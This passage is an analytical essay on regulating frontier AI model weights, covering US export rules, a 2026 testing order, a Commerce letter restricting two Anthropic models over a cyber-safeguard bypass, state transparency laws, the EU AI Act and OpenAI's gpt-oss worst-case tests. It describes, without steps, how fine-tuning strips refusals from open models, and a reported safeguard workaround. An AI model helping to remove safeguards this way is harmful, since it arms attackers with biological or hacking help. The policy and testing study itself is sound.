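The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an export-control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, mostly concerned advanced chips. It also created a control on the weights of closed models trained on 10²⁶ or more computing operations, the threshold used in SB 1047 and SB 53. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to another country. Officials would normally have refused one, but 18 destinations, including Japan and Germany, got easier terms. The control also covered closed weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology.

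The rule put no new limits on using a model over the internet. An American company could have kept the weights of Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, on a server in Virginia and sold access to customers in Brazil.

The Bureau singled out weights because someone who steals them can more easily remove a model's safeguards and can copy the file anywhere. A terrorist group that obtained the weights once might have the model's full abilities permanently. The rule exempted weights that a company posts online, although this reasoning applies at least as strongly to them because nobody has to steal them.

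The exemption relied on the export rules' existing definition of "published", which broadly means that the public can get the material and is free to pass it on. WilmerHale therefore noted in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that an open-weight model's status would depend on its licence. If Larch's licence let anyone download the weights but forbade sharing copies, Larch might not have counted as published.

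The rule also left a version of a published model uncontrolled if a company trained it further and kept the result private, as long as the extra training took no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The Bureau wanted to protect useful fine-tuning, but even 2 × 10²⁵ operations is a fifth of the main threshold and far more than anyone needs to remove a model's refusals.

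### How publishing one model could free another

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one. For example, if matching the strongest published model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could send the weights of a closed model trained on 2 × 10²⁶ operations abroad without a licence, even though that model is well over the original threshold. If someone later published a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to match, closed models below that figure would also be exempt.

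The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker closed model when they could download a stronger open one. It also wanted to reduce the rule's burden on closed developers. The first reason seems sound for general-purpose models, since a stolen copy would add little risk beyond that of the models already public.

The rule's weakness was that officials would have compared models by the number of operations used in training and a combination of common benchmarks, which may reveal little about a particular danger. A closed model trained heavily on virology could be worse than the best open model at mathematics and coding but much better at helping someone grow a pathogen, and the rule would still have allowed its weights to be exported.

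The exemption also gave foreign publishers some control over an American rule, because a laboratory in China could raise the effective threshold for companies in California by publishing model weights. This was not an immediate problem in January 2025, when the Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Why the Bureau exempted published weights

The Bureau gave several reasons for the exemption. It does not generally require licences for published models. The best open models were also weaker than the best closed ones, because their developers had used less computing power and lacked some private techniques. The Bureau judged that, for now, publication did more good than harm. For example, small research groups could use open models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build many of the best translation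 tools.

The Bureau did not mention free speech in this explanation. Free speech may have influenced the general practice, given Judge Patel's ruling against Commerce in *Bernstein*. But the Bureau also wrote that the government would keep monitoring open models and consider what to do if the risks grew. It cited the 2024 report in which NTIA advised the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with set thresholds and decide whether to change its approach. If the Bureau had thought the First Amendment ruled out any control on published weights, it would have had little reason to keep open the option of controlling them later.

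*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes free-speech protection for code as a real barrier to restricting published weights, along with the practical problem that nobody can control the files after release. A ban could reasonably be expected to bring a free-speech lawsuit, but the constitutional point is poor evidence of why the Bureau acted as it did. The practical point is closer to the Bureau's reasoning, since the Bureau left smaller models alone partly because foreign developers already offered similar ones.

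On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it was withdrawing the whole rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as a reason that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. The Bureau planned a formal notice and a replacement rule but gave no timetable, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The withdrawal did not affect published weights, which the rule had never controlled, but it removed the planned control on closed weights. When Commerce decided to restrict two closed models a year later, it did so by writing to one company.

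### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. That sped up work on a federal testing programme, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. On 2 June President Trump set up the programme by signing the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

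Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together, so that people who protect critical infrastructure get the model early.

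The programme is voluntary, and the order says that it authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The order does not mention open weights, and nothing in it prevented the developer of an open model from volunteering for review. The tests concern only hacking, so a model that gave expert help with pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall outside the programme whether its developer hosted it or published it.

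Companies heavily influenced the final text. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with each model, which the final order cut to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that technology companies and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, lobbied against the draft because they thought it would burden American businesses. Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. Trump gives a similar justification in the order's opening lines, where he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

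Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CyberScoop that the order tried to avoid the "deeply concerning implications" of mandatory licensing. He also worried that officials might use the programme to punish companies for political reasons. That worry resembles the one in *Lakewood*, the newspaper-box case. But these were Jain's own reasons for liking the disclaimer, and the White House did not adopt them.

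### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed licensing, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two hosted models it had announced on 9 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before exporting the models or transferring them to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Export officials can use such an "is-informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company without changing the rules for everyone else. The letter did not formally contradict the order, whose disclaimer covers only the programme that the order created.

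Officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic disabled access to both models on the day of the letter but kept its other models available. The law firm described this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

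The government has not published the letter, so its exact legal basis is uncertain. Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Export law normally governs transfers of goods, software and technical knowledge. Fable 5 users receive answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using a model. The 2025 rule, by contrast, controlled where companies could send closed weights and did not restrict online access.

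### Legion's lawsuit

Within two weeks a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Legion is an American company that makes software for litigators, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It had built its product around Fable 5. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order suspending the directive during the case. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic was not a party to the suit and had thanked the administration for working with it to resolve the matter.

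Legion's reported arguments concern what Congress authorised. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claims the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the main export statute, and the law on emergency economic powers. Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model hosted in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That argument looks strong to me if the government relied on ordinary export law, since even the withdrawn 2025 rule did not regulate such access.

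A free-speech claim was also possible. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies had relied on its users' right to receive a chatbot's words, and Legion was a user that the government had cut off. But judges usually avoid constitutional questions if they can decide a case on a statute. If Congress had never given Commerce this power, a judge could have ruled for Legion without considering speech.

By the end of June, Commerce had authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the ban on Fable had ended. How Legion's suit ended is unclear. If the company regained access to Fable 5, the judge may have had nothing left to order.

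This suit is separate from Anthropic's own case against the Department of War, which does involve free speech. Anthropic alleges that the department declared it a risk and moved work elsewhere to punish it for its views, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting*. Several free-speech groups supported Anthropic in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Without deciding whether models or their weights are speech, a court could rule that the government may not punish a company for its opinions.

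If Anthropic had instead published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have achieved very little, because people in many countries would already have had copies and the export rules generally do not cover published material. To work, the letter would have had to arrive before the upload and require a licence for it.

That would have been much closer to the dispute in *Bernstein* than to Legion's complaint. If a court treated weights as speech, a letter from the Commerce Secretary would be hard to defend without the procedural safeguards that *Freedman* requires.

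### Does the August framework exempt Chinese models?

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework the June order called for. It did not release the text, the tests or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Accounts of the exemption for open models therefore come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, which officials discussed with companies at a closed meeting on 4 August.

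Accounts of the White House framework seem to disagree about whether it exempts Chinese models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the framework exempts open models made by US companies, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption the same way. But Bloomberg's sources said officials had told American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not face testing either.

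Ramkumar's report contains the likely explanation. According to his sources, the framework asks only the makers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to submit them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July, is excluded because it is both Chinese and open. An American open model is excluded only because it is open, so the exemption matters more for its developer. The two reports would conflict only if the framework asked for tests of foreign open models, and Bloomberg's sources said it did not. In any case, a voluntary American programme could not make Moonshot give the NSA a model.

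Remarks by Sacks and POLITICO, even taken together, also do not show that the exemption would end if open models suddenly improved. Sacks said in June that the order was meant for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", and not for minor updates, but he was explaining which new releases the order was for, two months before the exemption became public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published by POLITICO, noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones, but it was describing the market.

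Neither POLITICO nor Bloomberg reported any level of capability at which the exemption would lapse. In the 2025 rule, by contrast, the Bureau said explicitly that its judgement about open weights held only for now. The White House could add a similar condition to the framework, or drop the exemption, without changing a law or a published regulation, and outsiders might not find out immediately.

### Why the framework leaves out open models

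The closest thing to an official explanation came from Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, at a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas. He said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would harm industry and quickly go out of date. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration wanted more American open models after the recent alarm about Chinese ones. This is the publication's inference, though it fits what Cairncross said.

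Competition with China explains the exemption for American open models fairly well, but it explains the treatment of Chinese models less well, because testing those would not slow down an American company. Several officials were also hostile to Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and of improperly using the outputs of American models to train its own. But those accusations concern how Moonshot made its model, and the government could pursue them without testing the weights.

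Some officials had considered restricting open-weight models, and much of the technology industry objected. On 24 July, eleven days before the meeting, a large group of companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts on its website. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They accepted that open release carries real risks, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models with similar abilities. They also argued that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They wanted policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to base protections on demonstrated harm, but did not make a free-speech argument.

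The timing makes it plausible that the letter influenced the framework, especially since OpenAI and Google were among the companies expected at the meeting. But nobody has reported that officials changed the framework because of it, and the administration was already reluctant to regulate. The letter also isn't really an argument for this exemption. The benefits it describes, such as outside researchers finding and fixing weaknesses, begin when the weights become public. A voluntary review of up to 30 days would delay those benefits by about a month at most and would not prohibit anything.

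Bloomberg described the exemption as a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to want open models to face the same checks, because its closed models compete with free ones and a government letter had just temporarily cut the company off from its own customers. That commercial interest does not show that Amodei is wrong about the risk.

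Free speech is a weak explanation for exempting anyone from a voluntary review, because the government does not censor a developer by accepting a model the developer chooses to send. The free speech objection would be stronger if officials punished companies that refused, and Ramkumar reports that executives thought skipping the review would be risky. It would be stronger still if a future regulator could hold up a release. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Whether his plan raised a First Amendment problem would depend on whether publishers of weights needed the regulator's approval.

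The NSA can still test an open model after release by downloading the weights, but under the exemption the government loses the time before release. Suppose a model called Larch can find serious flaws in the software that controls water pumps. If its developer hosts it and volunteers for review, the government can spend up to 30 days looking for those flaws, and trusted partners can then use Larch to find more before the public gets access. The June order also set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs. If the developer publishes Larch without any review, water companies and attackers get it on the same day.

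## State frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act: what they ask of a developer who publishes weights

The federal review is voluntary and leaves out open models. California, New York and Illinois have compulsory laws on the most advanced models, and all three treat publishing a model's weights as deploying it. Large developers must publish information about a model's risks when they release its weights, and must report serious incidents afterwards. None of the three laws lets an official block a release. The European Union's AI Act lets officials restrict a model, but this does little about copies people have already downloaded.

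### Three laws from one template

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced its whole text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such rule.

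Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state House had passed 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The New York and Illinois laws use SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, and all three laws call someone who trains a general model above it a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

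| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has duties | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California |
| Does publishing weights count as deploying? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the release is mainly for research, development or evaluation |
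| Before or at release | A public transparency report; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | The same, and large developers must have filed a statement of their owners and contacts | The same as New York |
| After release | Incident reports within 15 days; yearly review of the safety framework; regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | The same as New York, plus the yearly audit |
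| Can an official refuse a release? | No | No, but a large developer may not deploy without filing its statement | The same as New York |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | The same as New York |

California and New York also do not count a model as deployed when its developer shares it mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. Illinois adds "researching" to that exception. A laboratory that posted weights for anyone to download "for research purposes" could therefore argue that it had not deployed the model in Illinois. The argument looks weak if most people who download the weights want to use the model. New York instead exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI.

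The filing rule in New York and Illinois is worded like a licence, because a large developer may not deploy a model without a current statement. But the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject one because of what the model can do. Officials therefore lack most of the discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

A developer could still object if weights are speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a village's rule that people going door to door had to get a permit, even though officials issued the permits routinely. But that case involved religious canvassers, some of whom might want to stay anonymous, and a company with $500 million in revenue would have a weaker objection to giving its address.

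### A large developer publishes Larch

Suppose the company that trained Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, is based in San Francisco and has $2 billion in yearly revenue. It used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train Larch. As in the SB 1047 example, its testers have found that an afternoon of fine-tuning removes Larch's refusals to help with pathogens.

By this point SB 53 requires the company to have a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it reviews safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify what the company must do if a model crosses one. The company could promise never to publish the weights of a model that gives expert help with a weapon, or only to consider the matter carefully.

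The company must follow the framework it wrote and can face a penalty if it does not, so the strictest limit on publishing Larch is one the company sets for itself. It can also change that limit, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the changed framework with its reasons. Larch's weights could therefore be online before outsiders learned of the change. Until then the old framework would still be on the company's website, and the law forbids materially misleading statements about following the framework. A careful lawyer would probably advise publishing the new version before the weights.

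The company then has to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release. The report must give a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output that Larch supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Because the company is large, it must also summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps it took under the framework.

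SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable harm from a release, and the testers have shown how easily someone could remove Larch's refusals. A report that described only the refusals could therefore be materially misleading, although the law does not expressly require the company to test a copy with the refusals removed. The company may redact details that would endanger public safety, as long as it explains the kind of redaction and keeps the full version for five years.

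The company could still upload the weights if its report honestly described the danger. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for penalties but does not authorize a court order to block a release. A $1 million penalty would be 0.05 percent of this company's yearly revenue. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general might try a general law such as public nuisance, which New Jersey's attorney general used against Defense Distributed. The free-speech arguments from the gun-file cases would then apply.

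After release, the company would not have to report a critical safety incident if a stranger removed Larch's refusals and posted the result. Unauthorised access or changes to weights count only if they result in death or injury, and downloading a published file is not unauthorised. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

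The company has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Without logs from published copies, it would more likely hear about an incident from the police or a newspaper than find the evidence itself. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour deadline starts running when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and a developer without logs may never know enough.

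The Illinois audit wouldn't close this gap. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, and recommends improvements. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit comes once a year, so it could easily follow Larch's release by several months, and the auditor has no power over the weights.

### A small firm alters Larch and republishes it

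Suppose a ten-person firm downloads Larch, fine-tunes it to answer every question, and publishes the result as Tamarack. The fine-tuning takes 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of the legal threshold.

Tamarack probably counts as a frontier model, because the laws count the computing power used for both the original training and later changes. But the firm is probably not a frontier developer. California and New York require that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the firm itself used only 10²² operations. Illinois omits those words and refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A state lawyer could argue that this includes the operations the original company used. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*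 (2026) reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models. Fine-tuning goes a little further than that, but the firm's case for exclusion looks strong.

Losing would make little practical difference to the firm. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold has to publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but the penalties for failing to do so apply only to large frontier developers, so the firm could publish Tamarack without a report and owe the state no penalty.

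The company that made Larch does not have to publish a report on Tamarack either, because it did not deploy Tamarack. If Tamarack helped someone kill 60 people with a pathogen, the company would probably have to report the incident once it knew, because publishing Larch had foreseeably contributed to the deaths. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, and the company would argue that the firm was.

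California's legislators acknowledged limits of this kind in SB 53's findings, which state, in the text from AGORA, that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that new legislation may then be necessary. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking the open-source community's views into account. A lower computing threshold would not catch the firm if the law still counted only the operations that the firm itself used.

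### A foreign laboratory publishes Larch

Now suppose a foreign laboratory with $2 billion in revenue trained Larch. The laboratory has no office, staff or servers in the United States, and it posts the weights on Hugging Face.

SB 53 covers any "person" who trains a large enough model and does not specify a location. Read literally, it requires a laboratory anywhere in the world to publish a framework and a transparency report. But courts generally presume that a state's laws do not govern conduct entirely outside the state. The Constitution also requires a defendant to have some deliberate connection with a state before that state's courts can hear a case against it. Selling hosted access to thousands of Californians clearly creates such a connection, but it is much less clear that offering the same free file to the whole world does. Publishing the weights may therefore make it harder for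 California to sue the laboratory as well as to monitor the model.

New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. It might therefore apply if a single New Yorker ran Larch on her own computer, even if the laboratory had never considered New York. The laboratory would then have to file a disclosure statement with the state or owe $1,000 for each day without one. To collect, New York would still need a court with jurisdiction over the laboratory, and foreign courts generally refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

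The states might instead try to apply their laws to American companies that offer Larch on their own servers. But those companies did not train it, and Davis Wright Tremaine interprets the New York law to mean that companies that only host a model are not frontier developers. California's definition is nearly identical. An American cloud provider could sell access to the foreign laboratory's model without anyone having published a risk assessment.

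The states might also struggle to prove that Larch was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because outsiders usually have to estimate the computing used for a foreign model. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider, in its yearly review, whether outsiders can check which developers are covered.

### Could a free-speech challenge defeat the disclosure duties?

These laws compel a developer to publish information about a model, so they raise a First Amendment question even if weights are not speech. The first court test concerns another California law, AB 2013. It requires anyone who offers generative AI that is "publicly available to Californians for use" to post a summary of the training data, including its sources, its size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. That wording covers published weights as well as hosted models.

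On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, California's law on disclosing AI training data, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). On 4 March 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning.

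Bernal thought that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech because people can use the summaries to choose between models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a company trained its model on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. As a regulation of commercial speech, the law would not face strict scrutiny. xAI argued that the state's real aim was to influence the views of xAI's models, but Bernal found nothing in the law to support that.

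Bernal still applied a form of intermediate scrutiny, the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, instead of the more lenient test for factual and uncontroversial disclosures. He was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient test outside cases about misleading advertising. California therefore has to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and requires no more than necessary. Bernal concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on that point, though not a likelihood.

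xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that AB 2013 compels "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, also filed a brief, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

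At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, and a win for California would settle only whether AB 2013 stays in force during the case.

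SB 53 would be easier to defend than AB 2013 where it requires plain facts, such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. It would be harder to defend where it requires a summary of catastrophic risk, because that takes judgement and experts disagree about the subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones but rejected state cancer warnings about two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. A developer could argue that the danger from AI models is at least as disputed.

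California's best answer is that SB 53 lets a developer reach its own conclusion, while the cancer warnings made businesses repeat the state's. Larch's developer can choose its thresholds and write that the risk is negligible if it honestly and reasonably believes so. California could also cite a 2024 Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a law on social media companies but suggested that a state could make them disclose their existing content-moderation policies. A developer would reply that SB 53 goes further because it requires developers to write a safety policy even if they had none.

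Open weights can also make it harder to treat required disclosures as commercial speech, a point AB 2013's critics could use too. Bernal relied on the summaries' usefulness to people choosing a product in a market. A company that gives Larch away to attract customers to its paid services is still taking part in that market. A charity that trains a model above the threshold, gives it away and sells nothing has a better argument that its transparency report is not commercial speech, and a court might then apply strict scrutiny. Under SB 53, the charity would have only the lighter duties unless its revenue was above $500 million.

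The other duties could survive a successful challenge to the requirement to publish reports. Under SB 53, if a court strikes down part of the law, the rest stays in force. Incident reports go to officials in confidence, so a state could defend them as ordinary regulatory reporting.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, but European law is more willing than First Amendment law to accept prior restraints. The European Court of Human Rights has held that prior restraints are not forbidden in themselves, but that courts must examine them very carefully.

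The EU does not require developers to get permission before publishing weights, but its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All of them must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this reporting to regulators with the public reports SB 53 requires.

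The Act exempts open models from the documentation and information duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training-data summary. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A research-only licence would not be enough. The Act's preamble says that openly shared models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. The US Commerce Department gave similar reasons for exempting published weights from its 2025 export rule, which suggests that a government can favour open release for reasons unrelated to the First Amendment.

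An open model loses the exemption if it poses systemic risk. The Act presumes this for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the states' threshold, though a provider can try to show that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside all three state laws but would be subject to the EU's full duties even if its weights were public.

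The company publishing Larch would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model had met or would meet the threshold, so officials would normally know about Larch before its release. It would also have to reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents and test the model, including by trying to defeat its safeguards. The Act therefore requires the company to reduce the danger its testers found, while SB 53 requires it to describe that danger and follow its own framework.

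These duties apply to foreign providers that place a model on the EU market, even for free. A foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, though officials would still struggle to collect a fine from a laboratory with no assets there. The ten-person firm that made Tamarack would probably not have these duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original, which for Larch is about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

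Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and request that the provider reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

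The Commission's power to ask for a withdrawal or recall is much more useful against a hosted model than against published weights. If the Commission asked the company to withdraw Larch after publication, the company could take down its own page and ask Hugging Face to delete other copies. The Act defines a recall of an AI system as an attempt to have it returned, taken out of service or disabled, and a developer cannot do any of those things to a copy it does not control.

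The Commission's request would also bind only the provider. A European company that built a recruitment tool on Larch has its own duties under the Act's rules on AI systems, so national authorities could act against the tool. Someone running Larch at home for purely personal purposes has no duties under the Act, and the police would have to rely on ordinary criminal law if that person used it to plan an attack.

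The Commission could use the two-week notice to warn the company before release that publishing Larch with removable refusals would break the duty to reduce systemic risks. It is less clear whether the Commission could order the company to withhold the weights, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which the company has not yet done.

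## OpenAI's gpt-oss: safeguards after the weights are public

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. The larger has about 117 billion weights and fits on one data-centre chip, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI trained both to refuse dangerous requests, but NTIA noted in 2024 that malicious users can remove an open model's safeguards by fine-tuning it and then distribute the result freely.

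OpenAI therefore also tested what the larger model could do after being modified for harmful purposes, and published the results with the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a danger level called High, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

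Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough of either to train such a model from scratch. They made one version as capable as they could in biology and another in hacking, and released neither.

They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. In biology, they also compared them with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

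| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating a biological threat | Above the expert baseline of about 20% (the shipped model scored 0 because it refused) | Level with the three open models, below o3 |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
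| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the median expert (42%) | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528, below o3 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) | Clearly above the open models, below o3 |
| Professional hacking contests | No clear gain over the shipped model | Below o3 |
| Attacks on small simulated networks | 0% without hints | o3 also scored 0% |

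OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals. The released model had not refused any of the hacking exercises, so there were none to remove. It failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. General progress in AI tends to fix such weaknesses, so the zero result from August 2025 is weak evidence about today's open models. The UK's AI Security Institute puts these only months behind the best closed models in cyber capability.

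OpenAI found that on most biology tests some existing open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. It had not fine-tuned the rival models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities. That strengthens the conclusion about gpt-oss, but it left the worst case for the models already in circulation unknown.

The conclusion also depended on timing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing. Until then the strongest open comparator was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the altered gpt-oss beat by about three to five points on a set of outside biology tests. A developer that looks only at marginal risk can justify releasing a more dangerous model of its own each time a rival releases a model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could reach High this way, and they advise developers to consider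 absolute risk too.

### The outside reviewers

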